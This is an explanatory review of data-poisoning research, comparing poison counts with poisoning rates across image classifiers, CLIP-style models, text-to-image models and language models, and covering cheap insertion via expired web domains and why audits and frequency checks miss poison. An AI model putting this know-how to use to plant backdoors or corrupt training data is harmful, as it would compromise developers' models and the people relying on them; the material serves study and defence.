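# How few poisoned examples can change models trained on large real-world datasets

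## Poison count, poisoning rate and exposures

In data poisoning, an attacker inserts or alters some of the examples used to train a machine-learning model. The developer unknowingly trains on them, and the finished model does something the attacker wanted. Large datasets are vulnerable because nobody inspects all of their contents. Developers train language models on text from the public web, and some car and robot makers use fleet learning, in which they train a shared model on data from many deployed machines and send the update back to them.

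Researchers long stated the size of a poisoning attack as a percentage of the training set, which in effect assumed that the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs grows in proportion to the dataset. For example, an attacker might need 1,000 bad clips (short recorded segments of driving) among one million to plant a dangerous habit in a carmaker's driving model. If the dataset grew a hundredfold, the attacker would need 100,000 bad clips under this assumption, whereas 1,000 would still be enough if the required number doesn't depend on the size of the dataset.

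A poisoned example is a training example that an attacker has inserted or altered to change what the model learns. The poison count, k, is the number of poisoned examples, and the poisoning rate is k divided by N, the size of the whole training set. The local share is the proportion of poisoned examples among the training examples that show the same scene, concept or class. The carmaker's first dataset has a poison count of 1,000 and a poisoning rate of 0.1%. If only 5,000 of its clips show level crossings, and these include all the poisoned ones, the local share for level crossings is 20%.

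### What the attacker is after

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, distinguishes kinds of poisoning by the damage they do. Availability poisoning makes a model worse at everything, as when a spam filter starts to block ordinary mail. Targeted poisoning makes a model misjudge one or a few chosen inputs. For example, the model might label a particular photograph of an aeroplane as a frog but still label other aeroplanes correctly.

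A backdoor is a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, which may be a word, an object, a pattern or a situation. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a vision system that fails to detect anyone wearing a shirt with a certain symbol, which acts as the trigger. A backdoor attack requires more of the attacker than targeted poisoning does, because the attacker must tamper with the input at test time as well as with the training data (*Wild Patterns Reloaded*, 2022). In return, the backdoor works on any input containing the trigger.

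Attacks are usually measured by their success rate, the share of test cases in which the attacker's intended behaviour occurs. If the vision system misses 83 of 100 people in the marked shirt, the rate is 83%. Targeted poisoning takes more work to measure because each trained model gives only one yes-or-no result. Schwarzschild and colleagues therefore averaged over 100 trials, each with a randomly drawn target, and even then a success rate of 50% has a standard error of five percentage points.

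### Three hypotheses about the count

The count that an attacker needs might grow in proportion to N, grow more slowly than N, or stay constant.

The best theoretical case for proportionality is a conjecture by Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*. They propose that no defence can tolerate more than about N/n poisoned examples in a training set of size N, where n is the number of clean examples that the most data-efficient learning method needs to judge a given input correctly. The intuition is that if one example in every n is bad, a sample just large enough to learn the task from will contain a bad example on average. If n is 1,000, the limit would be roughly 1,000 poisoned examples in a training set of a million, and 100,000 in a set of a hundred million. They prove the rule for several simple classification problems, including one in which every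 input has its own unrelated label and the learner can only memorise.

The conjecture concerns the best possible defence against an attacker who knows the distribution of the clean data and can delete examples as well as add them. Far fewer poisoned examples may be enough to compromise a model trained in the ordinary way. Wang and colleagues also report an earlier theoretical result, by Gao and others, that an attack is defendable whenever the number of poisoned examples grows more slowly than N. "Defendable" there means that some learning method withstands the attack, so a developer who uses a different method may still be vulnerable.

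The idea that the poison count must grow in proportion to the dataset is most plausible for availability poisoning. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) trained language models on partly corrupted text and measured the relative rise in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word, on clean text. The rise followed a power law in the poisoning rate ε, roughly C·ε^a. If training responds smoothly to the poison, a should be 2, because the model's parameters shift in proportion to ε and the loss near a minimum rises with the square of that shift. The measured exponents were not whole numbers, and they drifted with model size and training time. In their theoretical analysis, they examine rare, extreme examples in the clean data as a possible cause. For any positive a, an attacker must keep the poisoning rate constant to keep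 the damage constant. If the poison count is fixed and the dataset size N grows a hundredfold, ε falls by a factor of 100 and the damage falls by a factor of 100^a, which is 10,000 for a = 2.

The number of poisoned examples sufficient for an attack can also fall between a constant and a fixed share of the dataset. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, proved that for any learning algorithm trained on m examples, an attacker can make a bad outcome nearly certain by replacing about √m of them with correctly labelled examples. The theorem applies only if the attacker sees the entire training set before choosing the replacements and the bad outcome already has a non-negligible chance of happening without an attack. Because of the second condition, the theorem is more relevant to targeted errors than to backdoors, whose behaviour a clean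 model would hardly ever show by accident.

The number of poisoned examples an attack needs can also grow much more slowly with dataset size. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) gave already trained language models further training (fine-tuning) on 1,000 to 100,000 examples and fitted formulas to the results. The number of poisoned examples needed for a given attack success rate grew roughly as log log N, where N is the number of training examples. Under the formula for one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, increasing N from 1,000 to 100,000 adds between three and four poisoned examples to the requirement, whatever the target success rate. Souly and colleagues warn that many functions fit equally well over this range, that small changes to the data produce different equations, and that the result depends on which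 mathematical operations the fitting program may use. The experiments therefore don't justify extrapolating log log N to a billion examples, but within the tested range it is hard to tell from a constant.

The third hypothesis is that the number of poisoned examples needed is strictly constant. That paper's title comes close to stating this. In the paper's largest experiments, 250 poisoned documents were enough at every model and dataset size tested.

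For the carmaker, starting from 1,000 bad clips in a million, the hypotheses come apart as follows.

| How k grows | k at N = 1 million | k at N = 100 million | Poisoning rate at 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to N | 1,000 | 100,000 | 0.1% |
| As √N | 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.01% |
| As log log N | 1,000 | about 1,110 | about 0.0011% |
| Constant | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.001% |

### Why one dataset cannot settle it

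Most poisoning experiments take a standard dataset, poison various percentages of it and report the attack success rate at each. Suppose the dataset holds 50,000 images, and the attack fails at 0.1%, starts to work at 0.5% and works reliably at 1%. These results fit equally well with the attack needing 0.5% of the dataset and with it needing 250 poisoned images. With the dataset size N fixed, the poisoning rate is just the poison count k divided by 50,000, so any curve of success against k is also a curve against k/N. Testing more poisoning rates at the same N can't distinguish the two explanations, because they differ only in what they imply for other dataset sizes.

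To separate the effects of poison count and poisoning rate, an experimenter has to change the dataset size, N. One way is to hold the rate fixed while the dataset grows, so that the count grows with it. Attack success should then stay level if it depends on the rate and climb if it depends on the count. Schwarzschild and colleagues did this with several attacks on image classifiers, holding the rate at 1%, and saw no consistent trend. They concluded that the percentage poisoned is "not a useful metric for comparisons" between attacks tested on datasets of different sizes. Their result is evidence that the rate alone doesn't adequately describe an attack, but it doesn't show that the count describes it better.

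The other way is to hold the count fixed and change the amount of clean data, which tests the constant hypothesis directly. For language models, comparing across model sizes confuses this test, because developers train larger models on more text and a larger model may learn faster from few examples. Souly and colleagues therefore trained two of their four model sizes (600 million and 2 billion parameters) on half, one and two times the standard amount of text. Within each of those sizes, the clean data varies fourfold while the model size and the poison count stay the same.

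Measuring during training can partly separate the effects of poison count and poisoning rate within a single dataset. Souly and colleagues ran one set of experiments at a fixed dataset size with poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%, tested the model at intermediate checkpoints, and plotted attack success against the number of poisoned examples seen so far. By its 200th poisoned example, a run at 0.1% has trained on fifty times as much data as a run at 5% has by its 200th. Comparing the two runs at that point varies the amount of clean data, but it also varies the number of training steps.

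Whichever design an experimenter picks, the rest of the training recipe has to stay the same. When Schwarzschild and colleagues changed the optimiser and added routine image flips and crops, one attack's success rate dropped from 92% to 51% and another's from 88% to 19%. If two experiments differed in both recipe and dataset size, readers could easily mistake changes that large for an effect of dataset size.

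### Exposures

There is a simple reason to think that the count might matter more than the rate. Call one occasion on which training uses a poisoned example an exposure. Training proceeds in batches of B examples. With uniform sampling a batch contains on average Bk/N poisoned examples, and e passes over the data take eN/B batches. Multiplying the two,

(eN/B) × (Bk/N) = ek.

For a fixed number of poisoned examples and passes, the expected number of exposures does not depend on the dataset size, N. With 1,000 poisoned clips, batches of 100 and one pass, a million clips make 10,000 batches with an average of 0.1 poisoned clips each, and a hundred million clips make a million batches with an average of 0.001 each. Both give 1,000 exposures, though the larger dataset spreads them over more batches. Anthropic, the AI company whose researchers worked on the language-model experiments with the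 UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, makes the same point about models partway through training. At the same percentage of training, a large model has processed far more text than a small one, but both have processed the same expected number of poisoned documents.

This does not prove the constant hypothesis. Between exposures the model trains on clean examples, more of them when N is large, and these may partly undo the poison's effect. Exposures are also not interchangeable. In the image benchmark of Schwarzschild and colleagues, 500 poisoned images and 200 passes make 100,000 exposures, while 250 poisoned documents in a language model's single pass make 250. Only experiments can show whether a hundred exposures to one clip have as much effect as single exposures to a hundred different clips.

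The cancellation also assumes that the developer keeps the number of passes fixed as data accumulate and samples uniformly. If the developer instead fixes the number of batches at T, the number of exposures is TBk/N, which shrinks as the dataset grows. The 10,000 batches that gave 1,000 exposures at a million clips give only ten at a hundred million. A developer who draws rare scenes more often than they occur gives any poisoned clip among them more than e exposures.

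### What counts as one

A poison count is hard to interpret without knowing what was counted. The poisoned documents of Souly and colleagues averaged 1,680 tokens (words or pieces of words), so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training text of their smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Anthropic notes that an attacker who controls a web page could always make the page bigger, so the number of documents does not strictly limit how much poisoned text the attacker can add.

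Robot and driving data can be counted in several units. A demonstration is one recorded execution of a robot task, made up of many time steps, and a robot model may learn from each step separately. If a dataset holds 10,000 demonstrations of 300 steps each, and an attacker alters ten of them so that the trigger is in view for 30 steps each time, the poison count is ten demonstrations or 300 time steps. The poisoning rate is 0.1% of demonstrations or 0.01% of time steps. Likewise, an hour of driving makes 180 clips of 20 seconds, or 36,000 camera frames at ten frames a second. Demonstrations and clips are closer to what an attacker has to insert, while time steps and frames are closer to what affects learning. Ten poisoned demonstrations and 250 poisoned documents are counts of different units, so comparing them doesn't show that robots are 25 times easier to attack.

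### What it means for an audit

If an attack needs a constant number of poisoned examples rather than a constant rate, defenders must inspect more data as the dataset grows to have the same chance of finding one. A random check of 1% of the data finds k/100 poisoned examples on average, whatever N is. With 250 poisoned clips, that is 2.5 on average, and the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.99^250, about 92%. Checking 1% means watching 10,000 clips in a dataset of a million and a million clips in a dataset of a hundred million.

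Few companies would expand the review team that much. If the team still checks 10,000 clips when the dataset reaches a hundred million, it will find an average of 0.025 of the 250 poisoned clips, so about 39 audits in 40 will find none. If the attacker needed to poison a constant fraction of the dataset, there would be 25,000 poisoned clips, and the same audit would find two or three on average. As the dataset grows, a fixed-size audit therefore keeps its power if the number of poisoned clips needed grows in proportion, but loses almost all of it if that number stays constant.

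Even these figures understate the defender's difficulty, because they assume that a reviewer recognises a poisoned clip on sight. NIST describes clean-label attacks, in which the attacker leaves the labels alone, so there is no wrong label for a reviewer to catch. According to NIST, automated methods that remove suspicious training data also work better when the attacker controls a relatively large fraction of it. If the number of poisoned clips stays constant, that fraction shrinks as the fleet uploads more driving data.

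## Image-caption models: three to 300 images among three million

Experiments on image-caption models provided early evidence that an attacker may not need to control a sizeable percentage of the training data. These models learn from pictures and the text that accompanies them on the web. OpenAI's CLIP, the best known, learned from 400 million image-caption pairs. In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis (2021) trained similar models on three million pairs. With three poisoned pairs, the models mislabelled a chosen image in 40% of attempts. With about 300, they acquired a backdoor that worked about half the time.

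### How a false caption changes an image model

CLIP consists of two neural networks, one for images and one for text. Each turns its input into an embedding, a list of numbers that gives the input's position in a shared space. Contrastive training takes a batch of image-caption pairs, 1,024 in Carlini and Terzis's experiments, and adjusts both networks so that each image's embedding moves closer to that of its own caption and further from those of the other 1,023. The trained model can then sort images into classes it was never explicitly taught, a task called zero-shot classification. The user writes a description of each class, such as "a photo of a cat" and "a photo of a dog", and the model picks the one whose embedding is closest to the image's.

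A poisoned pair joins an image to a caption from the wrong class, such as a photograph of a dog to a sentence about basketball. Training can reconcile the two by moving the photograph's representation towards basketball, as the attacker wants, or by moving the sentence's representation towards dogs, which leaves the photograph correctly classified. Carlini and Terzis therefore used varied captions about the wrong class. When many different sentences accompany the same photograph, moving the photograph is simpler than moving every sentence.

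The target image is thus in the training data with a false caption, and the model only has to memorise that pairing. Clean-label attacks on ordinary image classifiers are harder, because the attacker has to change how the model classifies one image by using other images whose labels look right. This difference matters when comparing the numbers below with older ones.

### Three pairs in three million

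Carlini and Terzis used two datasets of captioned web images, Conceptual Captions (three million pairs) and a 15-million-pair subset of YFCC. For each attack they chose a random target image and a random wrong class from the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard image-classification dataset, and inserted between one and 512 poisoned pairs. Each model trained for 30 passes over the data, and each success rate comes from 32 models. Training one model took roughly 100 GPU-hours on Conceptual Captions and 600 on the YFCC subset.

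Attacks with three poisoned pairs in three million succeeded 40% of the time, compared with 0.1% for a random guess among 1,000 classes. With 15 poisoned pairs in 15 million, they succeeded 20% of the time. Neither the poisoning rate alone, which was one in a million in both cases, nor the number of poisoned pairs alone would lead us to expect this drop. Carlini and Terzis remark that the larger dataset "isn't much harder" to poison, which is fair as a statement about rates, but the attack on it used five times as many poisoned pairs and succeeded half as often.

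The 20-point gap is weak evidence, however. With 32 models, the standard errors are about nine and seven percentage points, so the gap is a little under twice its own standard error. The two datasets also differ in content, not just size.

Backdoors took about a hundred times as many poisoned examples, presumably because the model has to learn a rule that holds for any image carrying the trigger. The trigger was a small checkerboard patch covering less than 1% of the picture. Carlini and Terzis tried poison counts from 150 to 1,500 in Conceptual Captions and trained 32 models for each count, using about 10,000 GPU-hours in total. At 300 poisoned pairs, or 0.01%, the backdoor worked about 50% of the time in zero-shot classification. None of the poisoned models was significantly less accurate on clean images, so a developer who checked only ordinary accuracy would have missed the backdoor.

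### Changing the size of the dataset

Training 32 models for every combination of poison count and dataset size would have taken too much compute, so Carlini and Terzis tested the effect of dataset size with a measure steady enough to need only eight models per estimate. They put the trigger on many images and measured how similar the embeddings of those images became. Two ordinary images have an average similarity of about 0.1. After training with 300 poisoned pairs in three million, two images with the trigger had a similarity of 0.78. They express this gap as a z-score, roughly the number of standard deviations by which images with the trigger are more alike than ordinary ones, which was about five in this case.

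They then trained on subsets of Conceptual Captions, from 50,000 pairs up to the full three million, with either 75 or 300 poisoned pairs.

| Training pairs | Rate with 75 poisoned | Backdoor with 75 | Rate with 300 poisoned | Backdoor with 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 0.15% | strong | 0.6% | strong |
| 1 million | 0.0075% | strong | 0.03% | strong |
| 2 million | 0.00375% | weaker | 0.015% | strong |
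| 3 million | 0.0025% | weaker | 0.01% | strong |

With 300 poisoned pairs, the backdoor stayed just as strong when the dataset grew sixtyfold. Carlini and Terzis infer that once the number of poisoned pairs passes a threshold, the dataset can grow without weakening the attack. The results make it hard to believe that the backdoor's strength depends smoothly on the poisoning rate.

The results are less clear on whether the attack needs a minimum number of poisoned pairs or a minimum share of the dataset. The poisoning rate was at least 0.0075% in every case where the backdoor stayed strong, and 0.00375% or less in both cases where it weakened. The whole table therefore fits a rule that the attack needs about 0.005% of the dataset, but it also fits a rule that the number needed rises slowly with dataset size from somewhere below 75. If the first rule were right, 300 poisoned pairs would start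 to fail in a dataset of between four and eight million pairs, but the experiment stopped at three million.

The table rules out a strictly constant count, since 75 poisoned pairs were enough in a dataset of one million but not in one of three million. The number of exposures can't explain the difference, since it was 2,250 at every dataset size. But the exposures were more spread out in larger datasets. An average batch contained one or two poisoned pairs in the smallest dataset, while only about one batch in 39 contained any in the largest. So the ablation supports a count that stays constant within a range and then rises, though the experiment couldn't measure how fast.

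The z-score measures how closely images with the trigger resemble one another, but not whether the model assigns them to the attacker's class. A model trained on 50,000 pairs has learned little about most classes, so it might cluster these images tightly without assigning them to that class. The attack success rate could therefore change while the z-score stays flat.

Carlini and Terzis also varied the size of the model. A model with one million parameters never acquired the backdoor. At five million parameters, the z-score was 5.4 in some runs and 0.3 in others, and at 30 million it was always between 5.1 and 5.9. Developers usually enlarge the model along with the dataset, so the larger model could undo some of the protection that extra clean data might offer. However, Souly and colleagues later found that attack success hardly varied with size among much larger language models.

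### What the older percentages meant

Carlini and Terzis compare their figures with earlier work, in which clean-label backdoors needed on average about 1% of the training data, and attacks on semi-supervised learning, where only some examples have labels, needed 0.1%. One per cent of CLIP's training data would be four million images. Compared with these earlier attacks, poisoning 0.01% of the data for a backdoor, or 0.0001% to target a single image, looks like an enormous gain for the attacker.

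Much of the difference in percentage comes from dataset size. Researchers tested many of the earlier attacks on CIFAR-10, which has only 50,000 training images, so 1% of it is 500. When Schwarzschild and colleagues reproduced four published attacks in their original settings, the attacks used five, 50, 500 and 800 poisoned images and succeeded between 69% and 92% of the time. Those counts are comparable to the three to 300 that Carlini and Terzis used.

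The same few hundred images might not have worked in a larger dataset. Schwarzschild and colleagues held the poisoning rate at 1% while increasing the size of the dataset, and their results give some idea of how unpredictable the effect of size is. The table shows the success rates of four attacks. The first two target a single image, and the other two plant backdoors.

| Attack | 5 poisoned in 500 | 25 in 2,500 | 100 in 10,000 | 300 in 30,000 | 500 in 50,000 |
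|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 46% | 67% | 72% | 72% | 78% |
| Convex polytope | 100% | 98% | 82% | 55% | 26% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 6% | 2% | 4% | 30% | 92% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 26% | 43% | 55% | 59% | 53% |

The clean-label backdoor's results were consistent with a count threshold. At a constant poisoning rate, it hardly ever worked with 200 poisoned images or fewer, but its success rate climbed steeply to 92% at 500. The convex polytope attack's success rate fell from 100% to 26% as the number of poisoned images rose a hundredfold, so keeping the poisoning rate constant was not enough to maintain its success as the dataset grew.

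Each attack first ran in its own training set-up. Schwarzschild and colleagues then repeated the test with a common recipe, taking a model already trained on other images and retraining it on the poisoned data. Under this recipe, none of the four attacks exceeded 33% success at any dataset size, and the clean-label backdoor never passed 5%, even with 500 poisoned images. Its threshold of a few hundred images therefore depended on both the attack and the training recipe.

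### The same 500 pairs against different targets

The number of poisoned examples needed also depends on which class the attacker wants the model to predict. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Data Poisoning based Backdoor Attacks to Contrastive Learning*, tested Carlini and Terzis's backdoor attack with five target classes, one at a time. They poisoned 500 (0.1%) of the 500,000 pairs in a subset of Conceptual Captions and kept the rest of the setup the same for each class, including 30 passes over the data. They compared the results with those of their own attack, CorruptEncoder, using the same number of poisoned pairs.

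| Target class | Carlini and Terzis's attack | CorruptEncoder |
|---|---|---|
| Street sign | 94% | 98% |
| Ski mask | 96% | 97% |
| Rottweiler | 0% | 57% |
| Komondor (a breed of dog) | 0% | 61% |
| Lorikeet (a kind of parrot) | 0.1% | 89% |

Zhang and colleagues think the older attack failed on three classes because the dataset contains few pairs about them. The attack's poisoned pairs connect the trigger to the words "a photo of a Rottweiler", but if the model has hardly ever seen a Rottweiler with a matching caption, it doesn't connect those words to the animal. CorruptEncoder uses some of its 500 pairs to teach that connection. The explanation is plausible, and CorruptEncoder's better results on exactly these three classes support it, but there are only five classes in total, and they differ in more than frequency.

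The way Zhang and colleagues scored the attacks may explain part of the failure. They trained a simple classifier on the embeddings of labelled photographs, so an attack succeeded only if images with the trigger landed near real photographs of Rottweilers. A zero-shot classifier compares images with the words directly. If a model placed triggered images near the word "Rottweiler" but far from photographs of the dogs, the attack would fail the first test but might still work in zero-shot use. Carlini and Terzis had observed that a backdoor could work in zero-shot classification but fail with a classifier trained on embeddings.

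The figure of 300 images applies to particular targets. Rarity made these attacks harder, but in other settings a rare concept helps the attacker because a few poisoned examples make up a large share of the examples of that concept.

The number of poisoned examples needed also depends on the attacker's choice of captions. In *ToxicTextCLIP*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) attacked 24 target images with 35 poisoned captions each, in models trained for ten passes on a million pairs from Conceptual Captions. An earlier method succeeded on 15 of the 24 images (62.5%). Captions that Yao and colleagues had selected and rewritten to suit the wrong class succeeded on 23 (95.8%). On a million pairs from YFCC, the success rates were 66.7% and 91.7% respectively. Using more than 35 captions per image did not raise the success rate further. Three published defences reduced the 95.8% to between 64% and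 75%.

A better-designed attack may need fewer poisoned examples, so a measured count is only an upper limit on what an attacker needs. Yao and colleagues' result is recent, but their models are no larger than the 2021 models. They use the same type of image network and were trained on a third as many pairs.

### Four hundred million pairs, and the price of poisoning them

The largest test on image-caption data is some years older. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) trained one CLIP model on LAION-400M, a public dataset of about 400 million pairs. They worked on a private copy of the data, so nobody else received the poisoned images. They inserted 1,000 copies of each of ten target images with captions that mentioned a wrong class, and the trained model put six of the ten in the class their captions mentioned. They also inserted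 1,000 copies of each of ten other, harmless images to make a widely used safety filter flag them as unsafe, which worked for nine.

One thousand images are 0.00025% of the dataset. Compared with the three in three million of 2021, the count is more than 300 times higher and the rate only two and a half times higher. This doesn't establish that the number of images needed grows in proportion to the dataset, because the two attacks weren't equally strong and Carlini and colleagues tried no count below 1,000. The attacker in the LAION experiment could replace images but had to accept the captions already in the dataset. A hundred images might have done nearly as well, or might have failed completely. The 60% figure is also rough, with a standard error of about 15 points, because it comes from ten targets and a single model. Settling the question would take several such models trained with different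 counts, each for 32 passes over 400 million pairs.

The main purpose of that paper was to find out whether an attacker could get poisoned images into such a dataset. Publishers of web-scale image datasets usually distribute a list of web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the images separately. Some of the domains on the list expire, and anyone who buys one can choose what later users download from it. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could control at least 0.01% of the images in each dataset they studied for no more than $60 a year. For LAION-400M, that is about 40,000 images. Each of the two sets of 1,000-image attacks stayed within a $1,000 budget for domains, or about $100 per target.

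At these prices, $60 buys about 330 images in Conceptual Captions and about 40,000 in LAION-400M. The cost of an attack that needs a fixed percentage of the images therefore hardly changes as datasets grow, but an attack that needs a fixed number of images is much cheaper on the larger dataset.

Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that anyone had used this attack and found none. In Conceptual Captions, only one domain had both changed hands and begun to serve different images, and it was showing advertisements. Reviewers of the paper objected that the attack works only on datasets without cryptographic hashes, the standard protection. A hash is a short fingerprint of each image that the publisher lists and the user checks after downloading. The researchers replied that almost every large dataset of the past decade lacked hashes. Six of the datasets have since added them, but checking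 them rejects many harmless images. Of the 3.3 million images originally in Conceptual Captions, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched their original hash, mostly because websites had resized or re-encoded the rest. Hashes also don't protect against images that were already poisoned when the publisher recorded them.

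## Scarce concepts and small classes in image models

Even a very large image dataset contains relatively few pictures of any one thing. A picture of a sofa does little to teach a model what a dragon looks like, so an attacker targeting dragons may have to compete only with the clean pictures of dragons. The attack's success would then depend on the poisoned fraction of the dragon pictures (the local share) rather than of the whole dataset (the poisoning rate).

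In *Nightshade*, Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) tested this idea on text-to-image models, which generate pictures from written prompts. They tried to make the models draw the wrong thing whenever a prompt mentioned a chosen concept, such as a cat when someone asked for a dog. The attacker doesn't need to add a special trigger to the prompt, because an ordinary request for a dog produces the corrupted result.

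### How scarce a concept is

Shan and colleagues first counted concepts in LAION-Aesthetic, a dataset of 600 million image-caption pairs that developers often use to train such models. For each noun, they measured how many captions contained it, and then how many contained either it or a closely related noun, such as "puppy" for "dog". More than 92% of the nouns each appeared in under 0.04% of the captions, or fewer than 240,000 images. With related nouns included, more than 92% were still below 0.2%. The table converts their percentages for four concepts into approximate numbers of images.

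| Concept | Images whose captions name it | Images of it or a related concept |
|---|---|---|
| Portrait | 1 million | 20 million |
| Dragon | 290,000 | 620,000 |
| Anime | 160,000 | 220,000 |
| Alien | 52,000 | 72,000 |

Nightshade describes a typical concept as having thousands of training examples. That fits the one million image-text pairs used to train one of the paper's models from scratch, where each attacked concept had 2,260 related images on average. In LAION-Aesthetic, even "alien" has tens of thousands. Each concept there is a small share of the data, but an attacker who had to match its clean images one for one would still need a great many poisoned images.

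### How many images it takes to redefine a concept

Shan and colleagues attacked 121 concepts (91 objects and 30 art styles) in four models. They trained one model from scratch on a million pairs from Conceptual Captions, the dataset that Carlini and Terzis had used. The other three (Stable Diffusion V2, Stable Diffusion XL and DeepFloyd) had already been trained on about 600 million pairs or more, and the researchers continued their training on 100,000 new pairs plus the poisoned ones, though an appendix gives the size of this update as 50,000. They counted an attack as successful when a classifier judged that the generated picture didn't show the requested concept, which happened less than 8% of the time with clean models.

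A simple version of the attack used pictures with obviously wrong captions. In the model trained from scratch, 500 of these pictures gave a success rate of 77%, and 1,000 gave 92%. The attack needed slightly more pictures in the three updated models, where 750 gave 85% and 1,000 gave over 90%. Nightshade, the optimised version, uses images that still look like ordinary pictures of the concept. It reached 70–80% with 50 images and more than 84% with 200.

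The paper's best-known claim is that fewer than 100 poisoned images can take over a concept in Stable Diffusion XL. Those images made up about 0.1% of the 100,000 pairs used to update the model. Shan and colleagues did not test 100 poisoned images among the hundreds of millions of pairs in a model's original training data.

### Clean images of the same thing

The most direct evidence that the poison's share of images related to a concept matters comes from an experiment on the model trained from scratch. Shan and colleagues added increasing numbers of clean images related to the target concept and measured how many Nightshade images the attack needed to exceed 90% success. That number rose linearly with the number of clean images and averaged 2% of it. In a separate test on 15 objects, the simple attack succeeded more often on scarcer concepts. The correlation with scarcity was strong when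 the count included related concepts, but weak when it covered only the exact word.

If the 2% figure held in a model trained from scratch on LAION-Aesthetic, an attacker would need about 1,400 poisoned images for "alien" (0.0002% of the dataset) and nearly 400,000 for "portrait" (0.07%), so no single poisoning rate could describe the attack. If the dataset doubled with the same mix of subjects, the attacker would need twice as many poisoned images for every concept. The count would stay constant only if the new data contained nothing related to the target.

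The 2% figure greatly overestimates the poison needed for the updated models. They had seen an average of 986,000 clean images related to each concept, and 2% of that is about 20,000, yet 200 poisoned images were enough for a success rate above 84%. This is probably because most of those clean images came from the original training. If concepts were as common in the update as in the original data, the 100,000 new pairs contained only about 160 clean images related to each one, fewer than the 200 poisoned ones. So the poison's effect seems to depend mainly on the number of clean examples in the same stretch of training, and much less on what the model learned before. Later clean training didn't quickly repair the damage. A Stable Diffusion V2 model poisoned with 500 images still had an 84% attack success rate after training on 200,000 more clean pairs.

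The 2% share also can't hold for very scarce concepts. For a concept with 2,260 related images, 2% would be 45 poisoned images, but 50 gave only 70–80% success, short of the 90% that Shan and colleagues required. Where clean data are very scarce, the attack probably needs some minimum number of poisoned images as well as a sufficient share.

The boundaries of a concept are also hard to define. When Shan and colleagues poisoned a concept in Stable Diffusion XL with 100 images, the attack's success rate was 85% for the concept itself, 76% for its five or so closest neighbours and 22% for a wider ring of about 50 concepts. For the remaining roughly 1,900 it was 5%, no higher than in a clean model. The damage is limited to related concepts, but a defender who counted only the images captioned "dog" would miss much of the clean data that protects the concept and much of what the attack affects.

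A defender might watch for concepts whose frequency suddenly jumps. Shan and colleagues found that 300 poisoned images raised a concept's frequency by less than 30% in more than 90% of cases. The frequencies of 19% of concepts differed by more than 30% between two random samples of 500,000 clean pairs, so an alarm set at that level would often flag clean data.

Degrading a model's images in general again required poisoning a large percentage of the data. Stable Diffusion XL's images became worse overall than those of a 2017 model once 250 concepts had 100 poisoned images each. Those 25,000 images were a fifth of all the clean and poisoned images used to update the model. The model trained from scratch needed about 500 poisoned concepts for similar damage, or 50,000 images, roughly 5% of its training data.

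### Disguising a rare class as a common one

Experiments on image classifiers have given conflicting results on whether rarity helps the attacker, partly because they test different attacks. Some attacks aim to make the model mistake a rare class for a common one when the trigger is present. Others aim to make it classify images of all kinds as a rare class. Nightshade instead changes how the model represents the rare concept itself. The clean examples that counteract the poisoned ones are different in each case.

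While developing a method for detecting poisoned examples, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026, *RPP*) studied rare classes disguised as common ones. They deleted images from five balanced datasets to make them imbalanced. The datasets were MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (house numbers), and three sets of everyday images (CIFAR-10 and subsets of TinyImageNet and ImageNet). They used imbalance ratios, the size of the largest class divided by the size of the smallest, of 2, 10, 100 and 200. In "step" imbalance, nine out of ten classes shrink to the same small size, while in "long-tailed" imbalance class sizes decrease gradually.

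Their experiment on the number of poisoned images used MNIST and a small neural network. They took images from the nine minority classes, added a visible patch as the trigger and relabelled them as the majority class. Under step imbalance, 18 such images, a poisoning rate of 0.3%, gave an attack success rate above 95%. Since 18 is 0.3% of 6,000, this result must come from the two most extreme imbalance ratios, where the majority class has about 6,000 images and each minority class has 30 to 60.

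Lin and colleagues report that with 18 poisoned images, the attack's success rate rose steadily with the imbalance ratio. However, raising the ratio also shrinks the dataset. Deleting images to reach a ratio of 200 reduces MNIST from 60,000 images to about 6,300, so the same 18 images make up a share of the data about ten times as large. The researchers therefore ran a second comparison with the poisoning rate fixed at 0.3%. The attack still worked better on the imbalanced set, although a balanced set of 60,000 would contain 180 poisoned images, ten times as many. When they repeated this with fainter triggers, all nine types of attack did better at a ratio of 200 than on balanced data, by 6 to 23 percentage points, though none exceeded a 56% success rate.

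Neither the number of poisoned images nor the poisoning rate explains these results. Lin and colleagues think that a model trained on imbalanced data already tends to predict the majority class, so the trigger doesn't have to change its predictions as much. Another possible explanation is that poisoned images made up a larger share of the images drawn from the minority classes. At an imbalance ratio of 200, the 18 poisoned images were about 7% of those images, against 0.3% for 180 poisoned images in the balanced set. The experiment changed both the imbalance and this share at once, so it can't show which one mattered. The evidence on how many poisoned images are needed also comes from handwritten digits. In their main tests of detection methods on CIFAR-10, Lin and colleagues made sure that every attack succeeded more than 90% of the time, so those tests don't show how many poisoned images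 an attack on an imbalanced dataset needs.

Class imbalance also weakened several defences. One established method, which looks for unusual clusters within each class, caught 62% of the poisoned MNIST images at an imbalance ratio of 2 and 0.1% at a ratio of 200.

Pang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Tailed Backdoor Attack Using Dynamic Data Augmentation Operations*, argue that a model should instead be harder to fool about rare classes if the attacker picks the images to poison at random, because few of those images will come from rare classes. Lin and colleagues avoided this problem by taking all of their poisoned images from the minority classes.

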